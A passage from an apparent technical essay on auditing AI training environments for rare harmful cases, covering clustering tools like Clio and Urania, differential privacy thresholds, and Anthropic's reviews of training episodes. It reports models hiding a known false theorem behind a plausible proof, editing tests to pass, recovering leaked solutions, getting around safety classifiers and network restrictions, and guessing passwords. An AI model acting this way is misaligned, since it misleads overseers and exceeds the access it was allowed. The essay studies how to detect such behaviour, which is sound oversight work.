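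### Safety runs without the minimums

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and give a single case of extreme misuse as an example. They also warn that k-means may group rare topics poorly and that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Forty worlds are more than a single case, but whether they are enough to form their own cluster depends on k and on how similar their descriptions are.

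For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum counts or the privacy check on cluster descriptions. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link these results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised people can see them. An auditor of generated worlds could normally use this version from the start.

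Without minimums, a cluster from only a few accounts stays visible. In one case, Clio revealed heavy traffic from "several accounts" whose owners were reselling access to Claude. A minimum number of accounts might have hidden this. Tamkin and colleagues' other two cases of abuse involved large clusters from many accounts, one producing search-engine spam and the other sexually explicit role-play. All three are useful successes, but none shows that Clio can find a rare type.

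Clio applies its minimum counts after k-means has formed the clusters, so dropping the minimums ends suppression but not absorption. Suppose 25 of the 40 harmful worlds form their own cluster and the other 15 are spread over three warehouse clusters of 500. With a minimum of 50, the auditor sees no cluster of harmful worlds. Without it, she sees the cluster of 25, but the other 15 remain in warehouse clusters whose names haven't changed. If k-means had spread all 40 over warehouse clusters, dropping the minimum would change nothing she sees.

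Dropping the minimum does let her use a larger k, though. With a minimum of 50 and k = 2,500, the average cluster of 40 worlds would be too small to keep, and much of the map would disappear. Without the minimum, she can divide the worlds into as many clusters as she has time to read. Once she finds the cluster of 25, she can also search for the worlds most similar to it and may recover some of the other 15.

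### Scores, screens and better questions

Clio can rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is, and these scores don't depend on k or the cluster names. Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores on 200 conversations, half of which safety systems had flagged. That is strong agreement, but the sample was far too small to show how often Claude would miss a type of conversation that makes up 0.04% of a set.

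Averaging the scores over a cluster hides rare cases again. If five harmful worlds score 5 and the other 495 worlds score 1, the average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues omit clusters that average below 1.75 from one plot to make it easier to read. With these scores, a cluster of 500 would need 94 harmful worlds to appear in that plot. An auditor should sort the worlds by their individual scores. If Claude gave a 5 to 36 of the 40 harmful worlds and mistakenly to 1% of the rest, the auditor would have about 1,036 worlds to read, close to her review budget of 1,000, and her recall would be 90%.

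Screening the data before clustering can also help. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude answer yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, then clustered the ones that did. Staff examined suspicious clusters further, often with more Clio runs. For generated worlds, the question could be whether anything that happens to a person affects the reward. If 2,000 worlds get a yes, including 36 of the 40 harmful ones, the harmful share rises from 0.04% to 1.8%. Dividing those 2,000 worlds into 40 clusters would give an average of 50 per cluster, so the harmful worlds would be much more likely to make up most of one.

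The auditor can also change the question that Claude answers before clustering. Tamkin and colleagues note that this question affects which conversations end up close together. "What is the task?" would separate harmful worlds set in warehouses from those set in hospitals, while "What does the agent earn reward for?" might group them together. At the 2024 prices, asking a second question would add roughly $45 per 100,000 short descriptions.

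Anthropic found that Claude will name a problem in every conversation, however minor, if the question requires one. If an auditor asked how each world encourages harm, the 40 real cases could be mixed in with thousands of trivial or invented ones, making the map less useful. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations first.

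Auditors also need to test their questions on the kind of data they will audit. In the pilot, some questions that worked well on WildChat, a public set of conversations, produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. An auditor of generated worlds can usually check for them by reading the reward code.

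## Urania and the effect of differential privacy on small groups

Clio's minimum counts protect users in practice, but there is no proof of how much. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool from Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The guarantee limits how much any single conversation can affect the output, so it has to hide a conversation that is one of a kind. How large a group must be before it can appear depends heavily on whether the software is told in advance what to count or has to discover the groups itself.

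### What ε and δ limit

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm M. Take two datasets, X and X′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of an output by about 10%. At ε = 1, it can nearly triple the probability. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for outputs that would reveal a record. *A Unifying Privacy Analysis Framework for Unknown Domain Algorithms in Differential Privacy* (Rogers, 2023) gives the example of a list of popular words in emails, where one "word" contains a person's name and social security number. Adding noise to its count doesn't help, because its appearance on the list leaks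 the information. Developers therefore keep δ very low, for example at one in a million.

Now suppose a set contains exactly one world that rewards hitting pedestrians, and M shows only kinds of world that are in the set. If that world were removed, M would show its kind with probability 0, so with the world present the probability is at most e^ε × 0 + δ = δ, or one in a million. This limit is the same however harmful the world is. M could show the kind more often if it sometimes showed harmful worlds that didn't exist, but then seeing one would be weak evidence, because at ε = 1 M could be at most about 2.7 times as likely to show the kind when it exists as when it doesn't.

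Researchers who study outliers generally accept this conflict. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". *DPOAD* (2022) argues that detecting anomalies accurately requires relaxing the definition of differential privacy to some degree. *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou) proposes one such relaxation, called sensitive privacy. Another protects only the ordinary records and lets the algorithm reveal the anomalous ones.

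Okada and colleagues keep the original definition and report how many outliers there are, without showing them. They call a record an outlier if fewer than k others lie within a set distance. Even the count is hard to keep private, because moving one record can turn many of its former neighbours into outliers. In d dimensions, the worst-case change in the count is at least 2dk + 1 if the dataset is large enough. With k = 10 and five dimensions, that is 101, and noise large enough to mask such a change could easily hide 40 worlds. Okada and colleagues reduce the noise by adapting it to the actual data, where the worst case rarely occurs.

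### Groups of 5 and 40 in a private histogram

A larger group has a better chance of being shown because each extra record raises the limit on that probability. If M shows a group of one with probability at most δ, each extra record multiplies the limit by e^ε and then adds δ, so the limit for a group of two is e^ε × δ + δ. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the limit for a group of five is about 0.000086. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) gives a method that provably reaches the highest possible probability at every group size when each record belongs to one group. The result covers a family of privacy guarantees that includes this one as a limiting case.

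A simpler method, the thresholded histogram, comes fairly close. It counts the records in each group, adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, and publishes the group if the noisy count exceeds a cut-off T. When each record adds one to a single group, the formula that Rogers gives becomes

T = 1 + ln(1 / (2δ)) / ε.

With the same ε and δ, T = 1 + ln(500,000) ≈ 14.1. At ε = 1, the chance that the noise exceeds a positive number t is ½e^(−t). A group of 5 reaches T only if the noise is at least 9.1, which has a chance of about one in 18,000. A group of 40 stays hidden only if the noise is below −25.9, which has a chance of about three in a trillion.

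| Group size | Chance of appearing, ε = 1 | Chance of appearing, ε = 0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.000055 | 0.000003 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.000009 |
| 14 | 0.44 | 0.000026 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.0001 |
| 40 | almost 1 | 0.017 |

The last column matters because privacy losses add up over repeated runs. An auditor who has a total ε of 1 and wants to try four clustering settings has only 0.25 per run. The cut-off then rises to about 53, and the group of 40 appears less than 2% of the time, or less often still if she also divides δ.

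Some versions use a stricter cut-off. *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2017) uses 1 + 2 ln(2/δ)/ε, or about 30 at the original settings. A group of 40 would still appear more than 99% of the time, even with noise of twice the scale. But if the guarantee had to protect a person with up to five records in the same group, the general formula in Rogers would give a cut-off of about 71, with five times as much noise, and the group of 40 would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing.

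### From private clusters to keywords

A histogram works if the software can label each record without looking at the others. Urania has to find the groups first.

Urania starts much as Clio does, by summarising each conversation in one sentence and embedding the summary. A private version of k-means then finds cluster centres while limiting any one conversation's influence on them. This algorithm outputs only the centres, and Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips every cluster whose noisy size is below a minimum.

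For each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. A language model then writes the cluster's name and description from these keywords alone. It isn't given any conversations at this stage, so it can't reveal one even if it ignores its instructions. This is an advantage over Clio, whose privacy depends partly on the model following instructions. Noise can also lift an empty cluster above the minimum size. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords, so the map may include a topic that nobody discussed.

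The keyword step could hide a rare harm even if its cluster survives. Suppose the model reads 50 worlds from a warehouse cluster and picks "injury" as a keyword for four of them. Because each world can contribute five keywords, the noise has a scale of 5/ε. At the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tried, this step has an ε of 1, so the noise typically shifts each count by about 5. If most of the 200 keywords have a true count of zero, about a dozen of them will get a noisy count above 10. "Injury", with a true count of 4, would probably make the list only if the noise raised its count too.

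The word may not even be among the 200. Most of Liu and colleagues' methods for building the list include a private selection step, which favours words that many conversations share. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The cluster is named "Russian Language Support and Communication" without privacy, but "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology" with Urania.

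This loss of detail is partly intentional. Knop and Liu (2025) say in Google's announcement, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, that the noise keeps out unique or sensitive terms, so only keywords "common to multiple users" get through. The guarantee is narrower than that wording suggests because it covers one conversation at a time. A single user with many conversations on the same subject could get a keyword through without any other user. Liu and colleagues leave privacy for whole users to future work.

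### Topic coverage and the model judges

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public set of chatbot conversations. They compared it with Simple-Clio, a simplified imitation of Clio that they built without a formal privacy guarantee. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics in Simple-Clio's summaries that also appear in Urania's. In a separate test, a language model read a conversation and both systems' summaries, then chose the better summary.

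| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage | Judge preferred Urania |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No privacy | No privacy | 0.907 | not reported |
| 10 | 5 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.078 | 64% |

Each private run also used an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and another 1 for the keyword list, so the total ε ranges from 17 down to 5. A total of 17 is a very weak guarantee, since e^17 is about 24 million. Even at that setting, coverage was well below the 0.907 that Urania reached without noise.

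Between the first two private settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain types of conversation, though these can't be identified from their evaluation. At the strictest setting, about 300 clusters remained. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the clustering algorithm, which finds fewer usable centres as ε falls and places many of them far from the data.

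Differential privacy doesn't by definition require losses this large. With a total ε of 5 and a δ of one in a million, a thresholded histogram has a cut-off of about 3.6 and shows a group of four more than 90% of the time. Urania missed 92% of the topics at the same total ε because it had to find the groups with noise added. Liu and colleagues hope that a better private clustering method might recover some of the missed topics.

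An auditor can avoid the problem if she knows what to ask. She can have a language model read each world separately and check whether the world's reward rises when a person is hurt, then count the answers in a private histogram. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that already works like this. For example, a small Gemma model sorts transcripts from a voice-recorder app into topics, one at a time, and the system releases noisy totals.

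The system also lets analysts name the groups in advance. It then needs no cut-off, because a label that appears regardless of the data can't expose anyone. At ε = 1, the system reports a true count of 5 as 5 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the Count can usually be distinguished from zero. Differential privacy can therefore reveal that a small group probably exists if someone thought to name it, but auditors use clustering largely to find the types that nobody thought of.

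The judge's preference for Urania reached 70% with a keyword list that combined public and private data. Knop and Liu suggest that general, frequent keywords can make summaries more concise and focused. They may well be right, but the test can barely detect missed rare topics. The judge compares summaries for one conversation at a time, and 1,000 random conversations would include an average of only 0.4 from a type that makes up 0.04% of the data. The judge's preference for Urania rose from 62% to 69% while coverage fell from 0.723 to 0.271.

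When the model rated each summary separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both tools averaged below 1.4, so the preferred summary was often the better of two poor ones. Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice the loss of detail more easily than a model.

### The membership attack

To test privacy directly, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 artificial conversations, including a sensitive one about a medical topic. They ran the pipelines on the set 200 times and included the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. An attacker who knew the text of that conversation compared it with each summary and used the highest similarity to guess whether it had been included.

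The attack had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. Here the AUC is the chance that a random run with the conversation gets a higher similarity score than a random run without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", which seems too strong. With 100 runs of each kind, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could explain the gap between the two scores. The test also used an ε of 21, which gives an extremely loose formal guarantee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations weren't carefully designed for an attack and that a more sophisticated attack might do better.

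The score of 0.58 may be more interesting for an audit. The attacker had the exact text of a conversation that made up 1% of the set, but the summaries from a pipeline without formal privacy still barely revealed its presence. An auditor usually has less information and is looking for something much rarer.

### Minimum-cell rules in official statistics

Statistical agencies have long used simpler rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) run public health insurance in the United States. According to CMS's *Manuscripts & Publications*, a page archived in 2013, researchers can't publish a table cell below 11, whether it counts patients, admissions or discharges. They also can't publish a percentage from which a reader could work out such a number.

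Hiding one cell often isn't enough, because a reader can recover its value by subtracting the visible cells from the total. *4.4 Statistical Masking*, guidance from California's health and human services agency (CalHHS), describes complementary suppression, which means hiding a second cell to prevent this. It also suggests merging categories, such as replacing counties with regions. Like Clio's merging of small clusters, merging categories can hide a rare type.

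A minimum group size of 11 would show the group of 40 harmful worlds and always hide a group of 5. Unlike the histogram, this rule is not random, and it is much easier to explain, but it gives no differential privacy. Someone who already knows ten of the people in a cell can learn whether an eleventh belongs there by checking whether the cell appears. The output then depends entirely on one record, which violates the inequality.

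*Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that a plain minimum group size meets the definition of differential privacy if the publisher first draws a random sample. With ε = 1, δ at one in a million and the paper's suggested settings, the publisher would sample about 12.6% of the records and publish only groups with at least 18 records in the sample. A group would then need about 140 members to have an even chance of appearing. About five of the 40 harmful worlds would be in the sample, so the group would almost never be published.

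### Whose privacy is at stake in a generated world

All these rules assume that a record concerns a person. A generated world may or may not, depending on how the developer made it.

A developer might give the generator old customer support conversations so that an agent practises on realistic cases. The generator may change a customer's name but keep a rare illness, a small town and an unusual complaint. The rarest worlds are often the easiest to trace to someone, so there is a good case for setting a minimum group size for anything published about them. That minimum should count customers rather than worlds. If one customer's conversation seeds 40 worlds, the group passes a minimum of 11 worlds even though it describes only one person.

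The argument against the threshold is that it also hides the worlds the audit is meant to find. The harm and the personal details may be in different parts of a world. The details come from the customer record and mostly end up in the scene, whereas the generator may have written the faulty reward itself. An auditor could publish the reward rule without the scene, after checking that the rule contains nothing personal. The rule would often be enough for a reader to understand the danger.

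Other worlds aren't based on a real person's data, for example if the generator invented a warehouse from randomly drawn settings. Applying a privacy threshold to those worlds hides rare types without protecting anyone. The best reason to keep the threshold is that the generator may have memorised personal details from its own training data and could reproduce them. Searching the worlds for personal details would address that risk more directly than a minimum count, which is poor protection because a real name could just as easily appear in the most common type of world.

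A developer might also want a threshold to protect trade secrets or to avoid publishing instructions for harmful worlds. Those can be good reasons to limit who reads a world, but they have little to do with how many similar worlds there are. The case for dropping the threshold seems much stronger for worlds that aren't based on anyone's personal data.

Many sets will fall in between. Shen and colleagues, for instance, seed their worlds with passages from real documents, which may name people. An auditor therefore needs a record of what each world came from. Without one, a cautious auditor would treat the world as if it came from a customer.

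### Public totals and restricted access to the worlds

A developer can use different rules for the public and for auditors. CMS asks researchers to sign an agreement before they receive data, and the minimum of 11 then applies to what they publish, so they can study groups that are too small to report. Clio's safety runs similarly drop the minimums for a small number of authorised staff.

Suppose 25 of the 40 harmful generated worlds don't come from any person's records, and the other 15 come from the records of nine customers. The auditors read all 40. They can publish the 25 in full, but the 15 stay out of the public tables because nine customers is below the minimum of 11. The public report can still give the total number of withheld worlds across all groups, so that readers know the tables are incomplete.

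The system that Cheu and colleagues describe is much stricter. Devices encrypt their data, and only approved software in sealed hardware can decrypt it. Google's analysts receive only differentially private totals. The system also limits how many times it can use each upload, which would restrict an auditor's ability to rerun the clustering. The design is sensible for product statistics, but nobody could open a suspicious world to check whether it rewards harm.

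If auditors with restricted access read the raw worlds and announce that one rewards hitting pedestrians, the announcement depends on a single record, so it isn't differentially private. The developer can therefore claim the formal guarantee only for the public tables and has to decide separately what the auditors may disclose. Outsiders also can't check what the auditors read, so a clean result is less convincing if the developer chose the auditors.

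## Anthropic's review of reinforcement-learning episodes

A developer's own staff can usually read training episodes in full, without the thresholds that protect customers. Anthropic reviews these episodes before it releases a model and reports the findings in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and behaviour in tests. These reviews are the closest published practice to auditing training worlds for rare, dangerous cases. The reviewers mainly examine what the agent did, while an auditor of worlds also wants to know what each world rewards.

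### A false theorem among the training tasks

Anthropic used Clio and Docent, a transcript-analysis tool from the research lab Transluce, to review a sample of episodes from various stages of Claude Opus 4's training. The review found reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task as intended. It also found tasks that Anthropic had accidentally made impossible. The May 2025 system card gives no sample size or rates.

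One of these tasks was to prove, in the proof-checking language Lean, that all real numbers x, y and z satisfy

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²))).

If x, y and z are all −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is −3 × (−3 + 3) = 0, so the theorem is false. The task probably lacked a condition. Let s be x + y + z and let t be the square root. The right side minus the left is then

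(t − s)(t + 2s).

Since t is never smaller than s, the inequality holds whenever s is zero or more. The task would have been good if it had specified positive numbers.

The model found the counterexample and wrote in its reasoning, "I'm absolutely certain the theorem is false now". It considered telling the user, then considered adding a comment to the code, but decided that the user might not like comments. Its final answer was a plausible-looking proof with no warning.

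An auditor would struggle to find this fault from a description of the task. "Prove an inequality in Lean" describes a sound task equally well, so clustering would group the two together. The episode contains the counterexample in plain words. But in the worlds that reward hurting bystanders, sometimes only the reward code shows the fault, so the auditor needs to read both the episodes and the reward code.

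Training on impossible tasks can also reinforce bad habits. Lean would reject a proof of a false theorem, so this attempt probably received no reward, although Anthropic doesn't report it. If a language model had scored the answer on how convincing it looked, training could have encouraged the model to hide a known problem.

### Episodes and methods in the 2026 reviews

By February 2026, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 4.6, the review had its own section, called "Training data review". Three later cards describe a method based on recursive summarisation, in which a language model summarises the episodes and then summarises the summaries.

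| Model and date of card | Episodes reviewed | Method | Rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | A sample of unstated size | Clio and Docent | None |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Several hundred thousand | Recursive summaries, with every summary scored | About 0.1% for one behaviour |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Several tens of thousands | Recursive summaries and ad hoc exploration | None |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | About 1.5 million | Recursive summaries, plus about 400 full transcripts | None |

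The table shows practice only up to July 2026. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 (discussed by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic drew episodes from much of the training process, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts while training continued. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. For example, it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or worked out the scoring formula from a baseline score and optimised for it. Anthropic says such mentions of graders have increased, but its comparison with earlier models is anecdotal.

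The same review found that some environments contained the reference solution in a project's version history or in leftover build files, and the model recovered it. Avalon-M1's developers found a similar leak, so such leaks may be common in coding environments.

For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a clear increase in made-up information. One task asked for the total price of three water heaters, based on a catalogue and a shop's website, and allowed only a dollar figure as the answer. The model had no tools for looking anything up. It considered $8,200, $8,700 and $7,497 in its reasoning, then answered $8,400. Anthropic doesn't say whether the tools were left out on purpose. If they were left out by accident, then here, as with the false theorem, the model's behaviour points to a fault in the task.

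Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the largest review, which covered the final phase of training and thousands of environments. The clearest problem was that the model gave confident answers that its reasoning didn't support. More rarely, it reached one answer and submitted another without explanation. In one episode, its reasoning settled on a score of 0.85 several times, but it submitted 0.82. Anthropic also lists cases in which the model edited or deleted tests to pass, or worked around a restriction to reach credentials it wasn't meant to have, but gives no rates for them.

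Various Claude models read the full transcripts of about 400 of the 1.5 million episodes, and a person checked noteworthy claims. A behaviour that occurred in 0.01% of the episodes would appear in about 150 of them, but a random sample of 400 would have only about a 4% chance of including any of those 150. Finding rare behaviour therefore depends mostly on the summaries.

Recursive summaries can lose rare cases at every level. Anthropic doesn't publish its batch sizes, but if the model combines 100 summaries at a time, 1.5 million become 15,000, then 150, then two. A one-off behaviour with an 80% chance of being kept at each of these three steps has about a 51% chance of reaching the final summaries. At 50% per step, the chance falls to about 13%. Anthropic does use the tools to look for "rare-but-notable behaviors" as well as common ones, which should reduce these losses. Reviewers can also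 read the lower-level summaries.

### Scoring every episode against a rubric

For Opus 4.8, a model also scored every summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour was. This is a simple form of scoring against a rubric, a written description of what to look for. It avoids the loss from repeated summarising because each episode is scored before its summary is merged with others. Anthropic doesn't mention scoring every summary in the Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 review.

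If x is an episode, R is the rubric and T is a cut-off, the auditor reads every episode with

score(x, R) ≥ T.

This formula doesn't include any other episode, so each occurrence of a behaviour has the same chance of reaching the cut-off whether the behaviour occurs once or 10,000 times. With clustering, however, an item's label depends on the items around it, as in the HDBSCAN example.

But a scorer finds only what the rubric describes. If the rubric asks about lying, disobedience and exploiting graders, an agent that openly hits pedestrians because its instructions reward speed could get a low score on all three. Adding a question about injuries solves this, but someone has to think of it. Clustering doesn't need a rubric, but a type of episode has to be large and distinct enough to form its own group.

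With a broad question such as "Is anything here surprising or concerning?", the scorer can flag more cases that nobody anticipated, but it has to decide what counts. In a driving simulator where collisions are routine, it may not rate another collision as surprising.

Anthropic uses much more detailed rubrics in its automated behavioural audits, in which one model tests another in simulated scenarios and a third, the judge, scores the result. In the Opus 4 audit, the judge scored 414 conversations from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, including deception, unexpected initiative and bizarre behaviour. The Opus 5 audit covered about 3,200 sessions and used several dozen dimensions. The judge scores every session on every dimension that could apply, whatever its subject, so a conversation about personal finance also gets scores for political propaganda and harmful sexual content. This method would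 suit generated worlds well, because an auditor could have warehouse worlds scored for injuries even when their descriptions mention only deliveries.

Averages hide rare cases here, as they do with Clio's concern scores. For Opus 4, Anthropic also reported how many conversations scored above 5, a count that would include even a single case, but its main charts for the later audits show averages. Anthropic warns that absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and recommends using them mainly to compare models. A scorer that reads only summaries would still miss the false theorem if the summary were only "The agent attempts a Lean proof of an inequality".

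### The 0.01% rate for Opus 5

In the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs) involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. The completions came from Anthropic's internal traffic, which included some evaluations, so the figure is not a rate for training episodes.

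The detailed section gives the same limit for each of two classes of behaviour. One is attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal. The other is answers that mislead the user about how the model reached them, at least as seriously as in Anthropic's example. In that example, the model calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question, found no such option, chose one worth about 3,600 and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. The section describes a third class, which includes guessing passwords after an accidental logout, as "very rare" and gives no separate rate for it.

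A behaviour that occurred in 0.01% of 100,000 training episodes would appear in ten of them, fewer than the minimum cluster sizes of 30, 100 and 541 in studies discussed earlier. HDBSCAN's default minimum of 5 would allow a cluster of ten, but only if the episodes looked alike. Anthropic's examples of getting around restrictions include submitting a code change, searching the web and fetching a page. These examples share little vocabulary, so an embedding model would probably place each one near other episodes on the same topic.

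The rate also depends on the unit being counted. If an episode contains 100 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of showing the behaviour, about 1% of episodes would contain at least one case. In practice, an agent that runs into a restriction may try several times in a row, which would put the same number of cases into fewer episodes. Auditors should therefore state whether their rates refer to completions, episodes or worlds.

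### False positives

Anthropic doesn't report how often the scorer in the Opus 4.8 review was wrong. For a rare behaviour, even a low error rate can produce a list made up almost entirely of mistakes. Let π be the share of episodes with the behaviour, c the share of those that the scorer catches, and f the share of other episodes that it flags wrongly. The share of flagged episodes that really show the behaviour is

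πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

If 100,000 episodes contain ten real cases, a scorer that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other episodes would flag nine real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. To make half of them correct, it could wrongly flag only about one episode in 11,000.

False positives also inflate published rates. If the Opus 4.8 scorer wrongly flagged one episode in 2,000 for speculation about graders, then half of a measured rate of 0.1% would be error. Researchers read some of the transcripts, so they should have noticed if the scorer was mostly wrong. The review may also understate the rate, because it could only count speculation that the model wrote down. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that similar unwritten reasoning occurs in a "small but nonnegligible fraction" of episodes.

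A second scorer can remove many false positives. Suppose it is run on the roughly 1,009 flagged episodes and keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the others. That leaves about eight real cases and 50 false positives, few enough for a person to read easily.

This assumes that the two scorers make different mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors and wrongly keeps 5% of the rest, about 525 false cases remain. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This concern seems fair, and an auditor could address it by using a scorer from another developer or, where possible, a plain program. A program that checks whether an agent edited a test file, for instance, wouldn't depend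 on a language model's assumptions about which edits look reasonable.

### Cost per episode

Anthropic doesn't publish the cost of these reviews, but list prices allow a rough estimate. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives that model's price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. For an episode of 20,000 tokens and a 200-token summary with a score, the cost is

20,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 200 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.105.

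Reading 100,000 such episodes would cost $10,500, and reading 1.5 million about $158,000. Using a smaller model, at the price of Clio's first step, would reduce the cost for 100,000 episodes to around $900, if cost rises in proportion to length.

Asking another question is cheap once the summaries exist. With 400 tokens of summary and instructions and a 50-token answer, the larger model would cost about $325 per 100,000 episodes. An auditor can afford to add a question whenever she learns of a new danger, but if the summaries don't contain the answer, she has to pay to process the full episodes again.

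These costs may be one reason to screen only part of the data. For Opus 5, Anthropic automatically screened 15% of the reinforcement-learning transcripts. If that sample was random, a behaviour that occurred in 40 episodes would have a 99.8% chance of appearing in it at least once. The chance would be 56% for a behaviour that occurred in five episodes and 15% for one that occurred in a single episode.

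### Grouping flagged episodes by world

Anthropic groups its published findings by behaviour, although the Opus 5 episodes came from thousands of environments. Someone auditing those environments would do better to group flagged episodes by environment. The developer already knows which environment produced each episode, so this grouping needs no clustering or minimum group size.

The set of 100,000 worlds has 10 million training episodes, or 100 per world. Suppose the agent hurts someone in half of its episodes in each of the 40 harmful worlds, and the scorer again catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other episodes. In a single list, the roughly 1,800 correct flags from the harmful worlds would be hard to find among about 100,000 false ones. But when flags are counted by world, each harmful world has about 45 and an ordinary world has about one. If the errors are independent,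 a harmless world has roughly a one in ten million chance of getting ten or more flags. A cut-off of ten would therefore find practically all 40 harmful worlds and almost certainly nothing else.

If the auditor screened only 15 episodes from each world and used a cut-off of four flags, they would still find about 38 of the 40 harmful worlds and would mistakenly select one or two harmless ones.

In practice, the scorer's errors won't be independent. It might flag every episode in a harmless world full of crash-test dummies, putting that world near the top of the list. But the auditor only has to look at that world once to dismiss all of its flags.

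She can then use the rewards to decide which worlds to examine first. In one Opus 5 episode, the model fixed a bug when the user had asked only for an explanation, and Anthropic notes that the episode earned no reward. A world where the flagged episodes score higher than the others is more urgent, because training there strengthens the flagged behaviour.

Grouping by world helps much less when the behaviour is spread across many worlds. If the agent cheats once in each of 40 worlds, each world has only one or two flags, about as many as a harmless world. The method also can't find worlds whose harmful reward the agent never discovered during training. For those worlds, the auditor still has to score the reward code directly.

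## Finding small groups on purpose in cell biology and active learning

Rubric scoring can miss a harm that nobody thought to ask about. Biologists have a similar problem when they look for unknown cell types, and have built methods that search for small groups without a description of them. They can test these methods on mixtures of known cells and count what each method misses. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm picks the items that a person labels. The field offers rules for finding one example of every class when people can review only a small number of items.

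### Why ordinary clustering merges rare cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. Each cell gets a list of thousands of counts, called its gene expression. Software then reduces each list to fewer numbers and clusters the results, much as it does with embeddings.

In *CellSIUS provides sensitive and specific detection of rare cell populations*, Wegmann, Neri and colleagues (2019) sequenced about 12,000 cells from eight human cell lines. They identified which line each cell came from by comparing it with a separate profile of every line, then drew a test set of 3,989 cells. Two lines made up 90% of the set, and the two rarest had six and three cells (0.15% and 0.08%).

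None of seven standard clustering methods, each tuned to return eight clusters, gave the two rarest cell lines their own clusters. DBSCAN marked the rare cells as outliers, along with some common cells. The other methods merged the rare cells into clusters of common cells. The adjusted Rand index was still 0.99 for DBSCAN and 0.98 for the best of the others, because nine cells hardly affect the score.

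Wegmann and colleagues think the steps before clustering are probably the cause. Gene selection and PCA favour genes with high average expression or high variance across all the cells, and a gene active in only six cells has neither. A feature found in only 40 of 100,000 worlds has the same disadvantage.

### Features that only a few cells share

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *GiniClust*, select genes by the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every cell has the same amount of a gene's RNA and close to 1 if a few cells have all of it. For a feature with the same value in a share p of the items and zero in the rest, the index is

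G = 1 − p.

A feature shared by 40 of 100,000 worlds has a Gini index of 0.9996, while one shared by half of them has an index of 0.5. Ranking by variance would reverse the order.

The Gini index is also high for one-offs. An invented surname that occurs in a single world has an index of 0.99999, and a large set will contain thousands of these. GiniClust2, a later version, therefore runs density-based clustering on the high-Gini genes, so a group forms only when several cells resemble each other. It also runs k-means on genes that distinguish the common cell types, then combines the two results.

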